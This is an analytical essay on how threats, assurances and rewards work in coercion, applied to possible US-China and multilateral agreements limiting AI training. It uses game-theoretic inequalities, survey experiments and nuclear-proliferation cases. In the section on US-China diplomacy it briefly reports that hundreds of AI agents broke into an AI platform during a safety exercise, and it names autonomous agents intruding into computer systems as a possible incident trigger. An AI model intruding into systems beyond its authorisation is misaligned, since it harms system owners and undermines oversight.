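# Assurances and Rewards for Compliance in International AI Agreements

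## What is an assurance, and why would an AI agreement need one?

In international relations, an assurance is a promise that comes with a threat. One state, the coercer, threatens to punish another, the target, if it refuses a demand, and promises not to punish it if it complies. Researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit the development of advanced AI and punish states that broke the limits. The threat of punishment gives a state a reason to comply only if the state expects to avoid punishment by complying.

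A dispute between a landlord and a tenant is enough to separate the main terms. The tenant keeps a dog, which his lease forbids, and he keeps it partly because burglars work the street. The landlord could tell him any of these things:

- "If the dog is still here on the first of the month, I will evict you." This is a threat.
- "If the dog goes, you can stay." This is an assurance. The tenant gains nothing he did not have before the quarrel, except that the eviction does not happen.
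- "If the dog goes, I will take £50 off the rent." This is a reward, a benefit beyond the absence of punishment.
- "If the dog goes and somebody breaks in, I will come round and deal with him." This is a security guarantee, a promise to defend the tenant against other people.

The landlord can keep an assurance simply by leaving the tenant alone, whereas the reward costs him money every month. The distinction is less clear when the punishment has already started. Lifting an economic sanction ends a penalty, so it belongs with assurances, but the coercer has to act, and the target may well see it as a reward. Diplomats also use "negative security assurance" for a promise not to attack a state, usually on condition that it keeps some commitment, much as the landlord might promise not to enter the tenant's home at night once the dog is gone.

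A landlord who threatens to evict a tenant for keeping a dog also implies that the tenant can stay if the dog goes. The tenant may not believe this. Suppose he has heard that the landlord wants the flat empty so that he can charge a higher rent. He then expects to be evicted with or without the dog, so he keeps it. The threat has no effect even though he believes it completely.

### Deterrence and compellence

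Because the tenant already has a dog, the landlord's warning is compellence, a threat meant to make the target stop or reverse something it is already doing. If he had given it before the tenant bought the dog, it would have been deterrence, a threat meant to stop the target from doing something it has not yet done. The American economist Thomas Schelling coined the word "compellence" in the 1960s.

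A threat meant to prevent an action and a threat meant to reverse one require different things of both parties. Suppose a landlord warns his tenants not to keep dogs. A tenant who never gets a dog complies by carrying on as before, and nobody can tell whether the warning made any difference. A tenant who already has one must get rid of it by a deadline, in front of the neighbours, and lose something he has come to rely on. The landlord also has more to do, because he must set the deadline, check that the dog is gone for good, and then drop the case.

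Assurances also work differently in deterrence and compellence. Deterrence includes an implicit assurance that the coercer will do nothing as long as the target does nothing new, and each uneventful year is some evidence that the arrangement holds. Under compellence, the target often has to give up what the coercer demands before it learns whether the coercer meant its promise.

A demand that a state stop an existing AI programme is compellence. Companies in the United States and China already train and sell advanced models, and they are building data centres for the next ones. A halt would mean publicly stopping that work.

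A limit set well above anything anyone has yet built looks more like deterrence, because a state could obey it for now without changing course. But a government that has already paid for chips and power stations in order to pass the limit in two years may see it as an order to stop. So the coercer may believe it is making a modest deterrent threat and prepare only a modest assurance, while the target counts the investments it would have to write off.

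### What an AI agreement would ask of a state

The most obvious thing to limit is the size of training runs. To train a large model, a developer passes enormous quantities of data through it on thousands of specialised chips, often for months. A compute cap is a rule that no single system may use more than a set amount of computation, or "compute", in training. Caps appeal to people who design agreements because large runs need so many chips and so much electricity that outsiders may be able to measure them. Large runs also need large buildings, which make verification (checking that other parties are keeping the agreement) easier.

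An agreement might also forbid some kinds of research, such as work on getting more capability out of the same computation, or work aimed directly at superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. A steady supply of more efficient methods would gradually weaken any cap. Research is harder to check than training because a small team can do much of it without conspicuous equipment. An agreement could also control who may make the most advanced chips, who may buy them, and where they may be located.

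The parties could enforce an agreement by imposing economic sanctions on a violator, refusing to sell it chips, or sabotaging its data centres through cyber or physical attacks. One proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), relies only on the threat of sabotage, without a treaty. Each penalty calls for its own assurance, because a promise not to impose sanctions, or to end them, does not assure a state that nobody will attack its data centres while it complies.

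A state that accepts limits on AI gives up some of the capability that it expected to make it richer and safer, while its rivals' restraint may be little more than a promise. Because the capability in dispute is also part of its protection, the state needs assurance that the others will not use its restraint to get ahead of it, and that nobody will sanction or attack it even if it complies.

### Where US-China diplomacy stands

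As of early December 2026, the United States and China have no binding agreement to limit AI development. They have opened a dialogue on AI, agreed to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents, and reached an oral understanding about AI in military decisions, but none of these requires either country to build less or more slowly.

Even the dialogue between the United States and China on AI is recent. Their last official AI talks before 2026 took place in May 2024, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) by Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. President Donald Trump visited China in May 2026, and China's foreign ministry announced that he and President Xi Jinping had agreed to resume talks between governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue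 on AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry said the first session took place in September, during a round of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Expectations were low on both sides. Asia Times (2026) reported that in July Chinese state media and commentators were predicting that Washington would further tighten its controls on Chinese AI whether or not the two countries held talks, and that this would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. Commentators do not speak for Xi, but a government that expected tighter controls either way would have less reason to cooperate. On the eve of the September summit in Washington, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

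The summit produced the dialogue in its present form and the incident channel. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' published accounts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange "by" November, while China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" with another exchange "in" November. Trump prefers the name "super intelligence" for all AI, so the American title does not mean that the two governments are negotiating over superintelligence in the narrower sense above.

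Berkowitz (2026) noted at the time, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that it was unclear what would trigger the U.S.-China channel or what a notification would contain. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described a summit without major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

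Before the November meetings, analysts told VOA, the American state broadcaster, how the channel might work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that one trigger would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Earlier in the year, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, an AI platform, during a safety exercise. Triolo said each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, expected the governments to focus on physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

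A working communication channel would be useful to an AI agreement because a government could use it to explain that an intrusion was an accident before the other side retaliated. But such an explanation is about a past event and doesn't commit anyone to future restraint.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology, and to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted the absence of any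 commitment to slow AI development.

Six days later the US Commerce Department issued rules that restrict Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese firms can rent computing power instead of buying the chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected three days before Trump and Xi met again, on 19 November in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders.

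In a television interview the next day, Bessent said the main AI result of that meeting was the presidents' agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also reported his view that this had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

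There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on this understanding. VOA reported the following week that it had not appeared in any written statement after the talks. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but armed forces are not mentioned. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* found that neither government had explained how the arrangement would operate or how anyone would monitor it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asked whether a commander must approve each strike or could approve a whole operation at once. It also noted that in November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.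 Bessent's version of the new understanding covers far more military activity than that. Even if both armies fully complied, it would govern how they use AI and leave developers free to train whatever they like.

The newest statements are more about the general US-China relationship than about AI. At Shenzhen the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, told an audience in Washington that the United States was not pursuing "the strangulation of China" or regime change there. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) added that a military memorandum on preventing accidents was still unfinished, and that a fourth Trump-Xi meeting of the year was days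 away. That meeting will probably take place at the G20 summit of major economies in Florida, which Infobae's *Agenda de Sheinbaum en Miami* (2026) dates to 14 and 15 December.

Colby's remark is the closest thing to an assurance in the recent record, but it isn't one in the strict sense because he named nothing that China could do, or refrain from doing, to keep it true. He also insisted on a "favorable balance of power" in the region, and he made the remark about two weeks after the new chip rules. A Chinese official could believe it sincerely described American policy at the time and still not know what Washington would do if China limited its AI programme.

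Some who favour more cooperation think that binding limits should wait. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that the two governments should start with narrow technical risks, and that they might add red lines and restrictions on releasing models to the agenda only after gradual confidence-building has restored a minimum of trust.

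## Why does a threat fail when the target expects to be punished anyway?

A tenant who expects to be evicted whether or not he gives up his dog will keep the dog, because giving it up gains him nothing. Thomas Schelling wrote in the second chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), "The Art of Commitment", that "the object of a threat is to give somebody a choice." Someone who says "one more step and I shoot" must also convey that he will not shoot if the other man stops.

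A target that expects to be punished whatever it does may even have a reason to act sooner. Schelling pointed out that an enemy who expects an attack regardless gains by striking first, so the threat provokes the attack it was meant to prevent. Similarly, a government that expected sabotage of its data centres regardless might start its largest training run early, or move its chips somewhere harder to hit.

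### Why compellence makes assurances harder

A target of deterrence can see the coercer keeping its promise not to punish for as long as nothing happens, but a target of compellence must believe that promise before complying. Schelling's example is a demand to move back a mile. The man who retreats has to believe that the shooting will not start once he has moved, and that nobody will then demand a second mile. The only advance evidence Schelling could suggest was a long record of keeping one's word.

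Compellent demands also tend to be vaguer. "Stop where you are" is clear, but "go back" doesn't specify how far. A target that doesn't know how much compliance is enough can't tell when it will be safe from punishment. An AI agreement could partly avoid this problem by setting a numerical compute cap instead of demanding that a country stop "racing."

The coercer's aims may also change during a campaign of pressure. Schelling warned that starting one produces surprises and tempts a government to rethink what it wants, so even a promise that was sincere at the start may not match the coercer's aims by the end.

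Schelling said that when a demand takes a long time to satisfy, the coercer needs a pledge, a guarantee or a hostage, or else the ability to start the punishment again. A compute cap is such a demand, since a state that accepts one has to comply for years. The coercer would therefore want to keep its sanctions laws and cyber weapons ready. But the target fears these tools, so keeping them ready gives it a lasting reason to doubt the assurance that it won't be punished if it complies.

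### A simple model of the target's choice

A little algebra makes it easier to see how a stronger threat can produce less compliance. It needs five quantities, all as the target estimates them:

- t is the chance of punishment if the target defies the demand.
- s is the chance of punishment if it complies.
- P is the cost of the punishment.
- R is the reward for complying.
- V is the value of what the target would give up.

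A target that defies keeps V but expects to lose tP, so defiance is worth V − tP. A target that complies gives up V, expects to lose sP and collects R, so compliance is worth R − sP. It does better by complying when R − sP is greater than V − tP, which rearranges to:

(t − s)P + R > V

*The Art of Coercion* (2025), by the Brown University political scientist Reid Pauly, lists much the same considerations in words. The book examines attempts to stop countries from building nuclear weapons.

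Suppose a group of governments asks a state to accept a compute cap. The state values the training runs it would have to cancel at 40. The governments threaten to sabotage its data centres, a loss the state values at 100. At first the state thinks there is a 70 per cent chance of sabotage if it refuses and 10 per cent if it accepts. The governments then move forces into position and announce that they are ready to act. The state now considers sabotage nearly certain if it refuses. But it also suspects that forces assembled at such expense will probably be used whatever it does, so its estimate of the chance of sabotage if it accepts rises as well.

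| Situation | t | s | R | (t − s)P + R | V | The state's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the build-up | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 | 60 | 40 | Complies |
| After the build-up | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0 | 35 | 40 | Defies |
| After the build-up, with a reward | 0.95 | 0.60 | 10 | 45 | 40 | Complies |

The numbers are illustrative and do not estimate any real government's position. If the people who ordered the build-up consider only the cost of defiance, tP, they see it rise from 70 to 95 and conclude that their pressure is working, even though the pressure on the state to comply has fallen from 60 to 35. When the state refuses, they may well decide that the threat was still too weak and add to it.

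A harsher punishment might help. With t and s as they are after the build-up, the state would comply without a reward if P rose from 100 to 115. But the threat's effect on the state's choice is P times the gap between t and s. If the state comes to think sabotage is equally likely whether or not it complies, the gap is zero and no punishment is large enough.

Between these extremes, the state may comply with a coercer it distrusts. Pauly calls concession a gamble and notes that targets accept larger risks to avoid more severe punishments. With t at 0.95 and no reward, the state in the example will accept up to a 55 per cent chance of sabotage after complying if P is 100, and up to 75 per cent if P is 200. So an assurance need only lower s far enough for the target to prefer complying.

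The governments could have achieved the same effect as the reward of 10 without paying anything, by lowering s from 0.6 to 0.5. The reward's effect also depends on trust, which the table leaves out. A state that sees only an even chance of receiving the 10 will value it at 5, which leaves it indifferent between complying and defying. If states don't believe a coercer's assurances, they may not believe its offers of reward either.

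### Why would a coercer punish a state that complied?

One reasonable objection is that a coercer has no reason to punish a target that has given way. The coercer already has what it wanted, and sanctions and military strikes also harm the state that carries them out. If this is right, s is always close to zero, and the only thing worth studying is whether the target believes the threat. Pauly says many scholars of coercion have assumed something like this, and he thinks they are wrong.

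His own account centres on what he calls the assurance dilemma, in which the actions that make a coercer's threat more believable make its promise not to punish if the target complies less believable. A coercer could give up its means of punishment to prove that it won't use them, but then the target would have no reason to fear the threat.

Some coercers are insincere from the start. They may have already decided on war and want to gain time or appear to have tried diplomacy. Pauly's example is Japan, which kept its diplomats negotiating with the United States in 1941 after it had decided to fight. Others see a benefit in hurting a state even after it concedes, either to weaken it further or to impress other states. In 1975 Cambodia seized the American ship *Mayaguez* and its crew. Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, called for air strikes even after the United States had secured the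 crew's release, because he wanted to make clear that "it is we who define the hazards".

Pauly's more original argument is that a sincere coercer can also end up punishing a state that complied. One cause is that coercers often attach the same punishment to several demands, so a target that satisfies one demand may still be punished over another. Schelling had noticed this at home, where his vague threats of anger stopped working on one child when another pointed out that "Daddy's mad already".

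The same thing can happen when a new dispute arises after the target has complied. In 2023 Iran agreed to release five American detainees, and the United States agreed to unfreeze $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue, to be held in Qatar. Iran released the prisoners in September and the money reached Qatar. Then Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel, and Washington got Qatar to refreeze the money before Iran, which had kept its side of the bargain, had used any of it. An agreement on AI would face a similar difficulty if a government used the same chip restrictions to press for limits on training and to settle disputes over trade and military policy. A state that accepted a cap on training could remain under the restrictions because of one of the other disputes.

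Coercers can also lose control of their allies. Recruiting allies makes a threat more severe and believable, but each ally may want something different and may be able to punish the target on its own. In 1757 the British garrison of Fort William Henry, in colonial New York, surrendered to the French general Montcalm and left under terms he had agreed to. France's Native allies had come hundreds of miles for no payment except plunder, and they saw the terms as a betrayal. They attacked the retreating column and caused dozens of casualties. By Pauly's account, Montcalm's promise was sincere, but he could not make his allies keep it.

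If five governments can each sabotage the data centres in the compute-cap example, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of doing so after the state complies, the chance that at least one attacks is 41 per cent. Even if recruiting all five raises t from 0.7 to 0.8, the left side of the inequality is 39, short of the 40 needed. So a coalition of fairly trustworthy governments can be less reassuring than any of its members.

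Finally, a coercer may change its mind because of what the target's compliance reveals. A state that admits to a secret weapons programme in order to end it also reveals to its enemies that it lied, and they may respond with new demands or decide that no bargain with it is safe. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a scholar of nuclear weapons programmes whom Pauly cites, calls this the "cheater's dilemma". A government that had trained a model in an undeclared data centre would face the same dilemma if an AI agreement required it to declare all its facilities. Staying silent might seem safer than confessing, even if it wanted to comply from then on.

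These causes work over different periods. A coercer may never lift its sanctions, or may lift them and reimpose them three years later. Pauly thinks targets worry more about immediate betrayal, since a state that expects no relief has no reason to concede, while one that expects a few years of relief might still accept the deal. The single number s doesn't capture this difference, which would matter to a government deciding whether to dismantle a data centre that takes years to rebuild.

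### Power strengthens the threat and weakens the assurance

*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) treats relative power as central to the problem. A powerful state is more likely to win a war, so it is more willing to threaten one, and its threats are more believable. But it will still have that advantage after the target complies, so it can make another demand next year at little risk, and the target knows this. Power therefore raises both t and s, as the build-up does in the example.

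Cebul and colleagues' theory leaves open which effect is larger. A coercer needs some power, because it has no threat if it can't hurt the target. Past some point, more power does more harm than good, but they say that point is hard to know in advance. They also report a survey experiment that varied the coercer's power. They recommend that a strong state build a reputation for restraint by leaving alone the states that have given in to it.

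The political scientist Thomas Christensen argued that when American forces crossed into North Korea in October 1950, the advance convinced Mao Zedong that war with the United States was coming anyway, and that Mao dismissed later American promises of restraint. In 2002–03 the Bush administration demanded that Iraq give up its forbidden weapons but refused to promise that Saddam Hussein could stay in power if it did.

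The argument applies most strongly when one side is much stronger. Pauly expects threats between equals to be more reassuring, because each can punish the other for cheating. Cebul and colleagues likewise think that during the Cold War the prospect of mutual nuclear destruction made the superpowers' implicit promises of restraint easy to believe. This suggests that the problem is milder between the United States and China, which can do each other enormous damage, than for a smaller country that one or both of them ordered to stop training large models. The smaller country could do little if they then made a second demand. But the problem stays milder between the two powers only while they remain roughly equal, and a lead in advanced AI might change that.

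### Do weak states resist for their reputation?

Pauly cites a count in which stronger states got what they demanded through compellent threats only 36 per cent of the time. In *Goliath's Curse*, the political scientist Todd Sechser (2010) argues that a weak state that gives in to a threat gains a reputation for giving in, which invites more threats. It may fight a war it expects to lose to make the next aggressor hesitate.

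A strong coercer could in principle make up for the damage to the target's reputation by asking for less or adding a large enough side payment. But Sechser argues that military strength makes coercers more likely to underestimate how much their targets care about their reputations, so they offer too little.

Sechser illustrates the argument with the 1939 crisis between the Soviet Union and Finland. Stalin wanted to protect Leningrad from a German attack, and he demanded a naval base, a revised border and several islands. He had chances to accept Finnish counteroffers. *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, a separate chapter by Sechser, describes him as emboldened by the belief that the Finns would not dare resist, so he moved little from his original demands. Finland refused, and Soviet forces invaded on 30 November. Perhaps 127,000 Soviets died in the war, and Finland ceded more territory than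 Stalin had first demanded.

That chapter describes another way power can backfire. Its model predicts that stronger coercers will make larger and riskier demands, which makes failure more likely. In the inequality, V may rise along with t and s as a coercer grows stronger. A government that could have obtained a cap on the largest training runs may decide it is now strong enough to demand a halt to all of them, and get neither.

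Cebul and colleagues accept much of Sechser's work but doubt that reputation is needed to explain why weak states resist. They suggest a simpler motive, which is that the target expects the coercer to return with intolerable demands whether or not it gives in. Conceding then gains the target nothing, so it may as well keep what it has for as long as it can. A Finnish minister might have refused Stalin because he hoped that resistance would convince the Soviet Union to leave Finland alone, or because he thought Stalin would demand more after getting the islands.

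The two explanations differ over whether the target thinks its conduct today will affect what happens later. Fighting for a reputation makes sense only if it will deter someone, whether this coercer or another. If the target is sure that a single powerful neighbour will attack regardless, a reputation for toughness is useless, but the target will still refuse to disarm. A state that fully trusts the coercer might also refuse, because three other neighbours are watching.

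Compensation or a smaller demand addresses a state's concern about its reputation if the coercer guesses the right amount, but it does much less for a state that expects endless demands. Pauly objects that side payments do not address the sources of suspicion, and a suspicious target might even take a generous offer as a sign that the coercer intends to recover the money later. The reward in the table restores compliance only because the state was close to complying and believed it would be paid. If s had risen to match t, the reward would have had to exceed 40, and the governments would simply have been buying the cap.

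### When can a coercer do without an assurance?

Not every negotiation needs elaborate promises of restraint. *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* (Kydd and McManus, 2017) presents a mathematical model of when states use threats and when they use assurances. In the model, threats are widely useful because both sides lose something by fighting. There is therefore usually a range of settlements that both prefer to war, and a state can use a threat to get a better settlement within that range. Assurances are necessary only when war would follow without them.

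This differs from Schelling's view that any coercive threat requires an assurance, but mostly in what "assurance" means. Schelling includes assurances that go without saying, while Kydd and McManus ask when a state has to do something extra to convince the other side. If both sides can see that a deal leaves each of them better off than a war, the target already has reason to think that the coercer will stop once it has the deal. In the inequality, s is low before anybody promises anything.

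Kydd and McManus identify two conditions under which this does not hold. One is that the states value compromise too little. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and the war would cost each 10. Each expects 40 from fighting. If half of the prize is worth 50 to each state, they can split it and avoid the war. If half is worth only 30, because the prize loses much of its value when divided, each would rather fight.

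A public promise can preserve the compromise. Suppose that each leader promises not to attack and would lose 15 in domestic standing by breaking the promise. Attacking is then worth 25, which is less than 30, so the compromise holds. The figures are invented, but Cebul and colleagues attribute this mechanism to the model. They doubt that domestic embarrassment is strong enough to have this effect, and they regard it as at best an indirect link between assurances and successful coercion.

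The other condition is shifting power. A settlement that both sides now prefer to war may leave one of them much weaker later, giving the stronger side good reason to ask for more. *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* discusses the crisis of 1938, when Hitler demanded the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia. By giving it up, Czechoslovakia also gave up its border fortifications. Hitler had called it his last territorial demand in Europe, but German troops occupied Prague the following March. Assurance is most necessary in such situations, but a statement alone is a poor way to provide it, because a state planning to exploit the concession has the strongest motive to promise that it won't.

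Whether an AI agreement would meet these conditions depends largely on what governments expect AI to do. A government that thinks the first country to build superintelligence will dominate all the others has little reason to accept a compromise that leaves both sides with modest systems and the race unfinished. If it also fears that a rival could pull ahead during the pause, both conditions apply. A government that expects AI to spread and enrich several countries would find many possible agreements better than a conflict. It could sign one because it expects the other side to prefer the deal too.

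## Does the evidence show that assurances make coercion work?

Threats by powerful states often fail. In 2003, Robert Art and Patrick Cronin studied 15 prominent cases of American coercive diplomacy. According to Cebul and colleagues, Art and Cronin found no complete successes, and more failures than qualified successes. Pauly writes that American threats have worked 18, 29 or 31 per cent of the time, depending on how one counts. All three figures are below the 36 per cent in the earlier count of stronger states.

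These counts don't show why the threats failed. A target may resist because it thinks the coercer is bluffing, finds the punishment bearable, considers the demand too large, or expects punishment whatever it does. The success rate also depends on how success is defined. Pauly counts 21 attempts to stop nuclear weapons programmes by threats of sanctions or force, of which 15, or 71 per cent, succeeded. He counts any nuclear concession as a success, including a cancelled purchase or a temporary opening to inspectors. He attributes the rate partly to coercers' inventiveness with assurances, but adds that the rate alone is no evidence for or against his theory.

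Better evidence would show what targets believed when they chose to comply or defy.

### An experiment with a fictional crisis

In March 2018 Cebul and colleagues ran an online survey experiment with a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Each respondent imagined advising the president in 2025. In the scenario, China's fictional leader demands that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. If Washington refuses, he will take "active measures", which the respondent's experts take to mean harassing American forces until they leave the area. As an assurance, he adds that China looks forward to peaceful relations once the dispute is over.

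The researchers varied two details of what respondents read. Some read that the United States had military superiority in the region, and others that China did. All of them read that China and Vietnam had agreed in 2020 to divide another disputed island chain, the Paracels. In one version China had kept to the agreement since then, and in the other it had pressed Vietnam for more. Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, differences between the groups' answers almost certainly come from the differences in the text.

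Respondents then estimated how likely China was to challenge the American military presence if Washington refused the demand, and how likely it was to do so later even if Washington gave in. These estimates are close to t and s in the earlier model, the chances of punishment after defiance and after compliance. Respondents also chose one of four responses, from accepting the demand to rejecting it even if more than 100 Americans would die.

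| What respondents read | Belief in the threat (five-point scale) | Belief in the assurance (five-point scale) | Willingness to resist (four-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China had kept its agreement with Vietnam | No detectable change | +0.34 | −0.29 |
| China had military superiority | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.18 |

A record of restraint made the assurance more believable without making the threat less believable. Cebul and colleagues estimate that a record of restraint also made people about 13 per cent less willing to resist, after adjusting for age, politics and other characteristics. This is the most direct support for the theory, because the demand and the threat were the same in both versions.

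The effect on belief was modest. On a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means "as likely as not", average belief in the assurance rose from 1.72 to 2.06. The average answer moved from a slight expectation of more trouble after a concession to about even odds. China's record explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in answers.

The wording may also have inflated the effect. According to the questionnaire in Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances, Supplemental Appendix (Online)*, respondents who read that China had broken the agreement also read that Vietnam doubted China would "ever be satisfied" with a compromise, while the others read that Vietnam was grateful. Respondents were therefore given a judgement of China's behaviour that a real government would have to form for itself. The experiment also had no version in which China had no record with Vietnam,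 so it can't show whether keeping the agreement won trust or breaking it destroyed trust. That difference matters to a government deciding whether years of good behaviour will earn it trust.

### Why greater power still reduced resistance

The experiment supports Cebul and colleagues' view that power strengthens threats and weakens assurances. But respondents who faced a stronger China were less willing to resist, so the overall result in this case fits the more familiar view that stronger states coerce more successfully.

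The earlier model explains why, since the pressure on a target depends on the gap between t and s. Greater Chinese power raised belief in the threat by 0.40 points and lowered belief in the assurance by 0.18, so the gap widened by roughly 0.22. This is only a rough guide, because points on a survey scale are not probabilities.

The researchers also estimated how much of power's effect passed through each belief. The effect through the assurance increased resistance, as they had predicted, but the effect through the threat outweighed it. These estimates are less secure than the main results because the experiment randomised what people read, but not what they believed afterwards. Cebul and colleagues acknowledge that some unmeasured trait could have affected both people's beliefs and their willingness to resist.

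They suggest that the balance could tip the other way in a different crisis. The median respondent thought China was as likely as not to carry out its threat, so more power could still make the threat much more believable. If a target is already almost certain that the coercer will act, more power can hardly raise t but may still raise s. This is plausible and may describe many American threats against small countries, but no version of the scenario tested it. The claim that too much power can undermine a coercer's threats therefore rests on theory and historical cases.

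The experiment also offers little support for another of their claims, that strong states most need a reputation for restraint. A good record helped a strong China and a weak China by about the same amount, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference.

### Would leaders reason like survey respondents?

Cebul and colleagues accept that a sample of political leaders would have been better, but they argue that a sample of the public is a harder test of the theory. Doubting an assurance requires thinking past the immediate threat to the coercer's next move, and they cite research finding that elites are more patient than the public and better at anticipating what an opponent will do. If members of the public worry about the next demand, leaders probably do too.

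To check this, Cebul and colleagues reran the analysis on the 296 respondents who were over 40 and had at least a college degree. In this group, a record of restraint reduced willingness to resist by about 50 per cent more than in the full sample, and China's power no longer had a statistically detectable effect on resistance. Cebul and colleagues suggest that people who think more strategically worry more about what a strong China would do later, but say the smaller sample probably explains most of the lost significance.

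Even a 50-year-old graduate is a poor stand-in for a defence minister. Ministers have intelligence reports, rivals at home and years of dealing with the threatening state, and they may lose office or a war if they guess wrong. The survey also asked citizens of a superpower to give up islands administered by an ally, whereas targets of compellence are usually weaker than the coercer and stand to lose something of their own. The experiment is good evidence that people draw the inference the theory depends on, but it provides little evidence of how much that inference would influence a cabinet's decision.

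### What real threats add

In 2016, Todd Sechser published a statistical study of real threats. As Cebul and colleagues summarise it, targets were more likely to resist when the challenger was nearby, had been aggressive towards them before, or could project military power over a distance. Threats from such challengers should be easy to believe, so if belief in the threat were all that mattered, targets would have been less likely to resist them.

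Sechser attributes this to fear of further demands, but acknowledges that his data can't directly prove that disbelief in the coercer's assurances caused the resistance. Another possible explanation is that hostile neighbours tend to demand things their targets value especially highly, such as border territory. A target would then resist because V, the value of what it would give up, was high, even if it trusted the neighbour to stop there.

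Studies of recorded threats also miss some of the most successful cases of coercion, because a government that expects sanctions may abandon its plan before anyone threatens it. Pauly thinks the prospect of American sanctions probably deterred Australia and Egypt from pursuing nuclear weapons, and adding those two cases to his count raises the success rate to 74 per cent. If he instead counts as failures the cases in which governments considered coercion and rejected it, or attacked covertly without making a demand, the rate falls but stays above half.

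Broken assurances may be missing from the historical record for a similar reason. Pauly points out that a coercer nobody trusts will seldom obtain a concession, so it will seldom have the chance to break its word. Betrayals can therefore be rare even when fear of them is widespread.

### Pauly's historical method

Pauly uses sources including government archives, recordings and interviews to reconstruct what leaders were thinking when they decided whether to give in. He identifies 34 countries that had shown interest in nuclear weapons, 14 of which had faced threats of sanctions or force over their programmes, and studies South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran in depth. At each important decision, he rates how credible the threat and the assurance were to the target, then compares the same country at different times. This keeps much of a country's situation constant, although its leaders and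 enemies may change.

The ratings depend on Pauly's judgement. He says in a note that where he lacks evidence from the target, they reflect the coercer's strategy more than the target's perceptions. In those cases the ratings aren't independent evidence that the target believed the assurance.

He argues that Iraq made fewer concessions during the 1990s as its leaders concluded that no amount of compliance would end sanctions, while Libya gave up its weapons programmes in 2003 after Britain and the United States worked hard to reassure Muammar Qaddafi. British and American air forces helped overthrow Qaddafi in 2011.

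### South Africa's two disputes

Many countries wanted South Africa's government to end apartheid, its system of racial segregation and white-minority rule. The United States and others also wanted it to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. Pauly argues that South African leaders came to expect that they would be punished for apartheid whatever they did about nuclear weapons.

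In the mid-1970s Washington began to withhold fuel for a South African research reactor, and refused to return money South Africa had already paid for the fuel. In June 1977 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, removed South Africa from its governing board. The resolution cited apartheid, although the agency's work was nuclear.

Two months later the Soviet Union told Washington that its satellites had found a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. The American ambassador warned South Africa that a test would have the most serious consequences for relations. Foreign minister Pik Botha denied the accusation and asked for proof, and the Americans offered to show him photographs. Prime Minister John Vorster then cancelled a planned test, and South Africa pledged that it did not intend to develop nuclear explosives.

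South Africa went on developing nuclear devices in secret. That August its embassy in Washington had reported that American policy towards white-ruled southern Africa had so much momentum that even a change of heart by President Jimmy Carter would hardly slow it. Andre Buys, who later chaired a working group on nuclear strategy at the state arms company, described the choice this way: "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty." South Africa finished its first nuclear device by the end of 1979.

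Pauly's ratings for the four periods he examines are:

| | 1977 | 1985 | 1986–88 | 1989–93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the threat believable? | Very | Very | Very | Very |
| How severe was it? | Mild | Severe | Severe | Severe |
| Was the assurance believable? | Somewhat | Barely | Barely | Very |
| Did South Africa concede? | In part | No | No | Yes |

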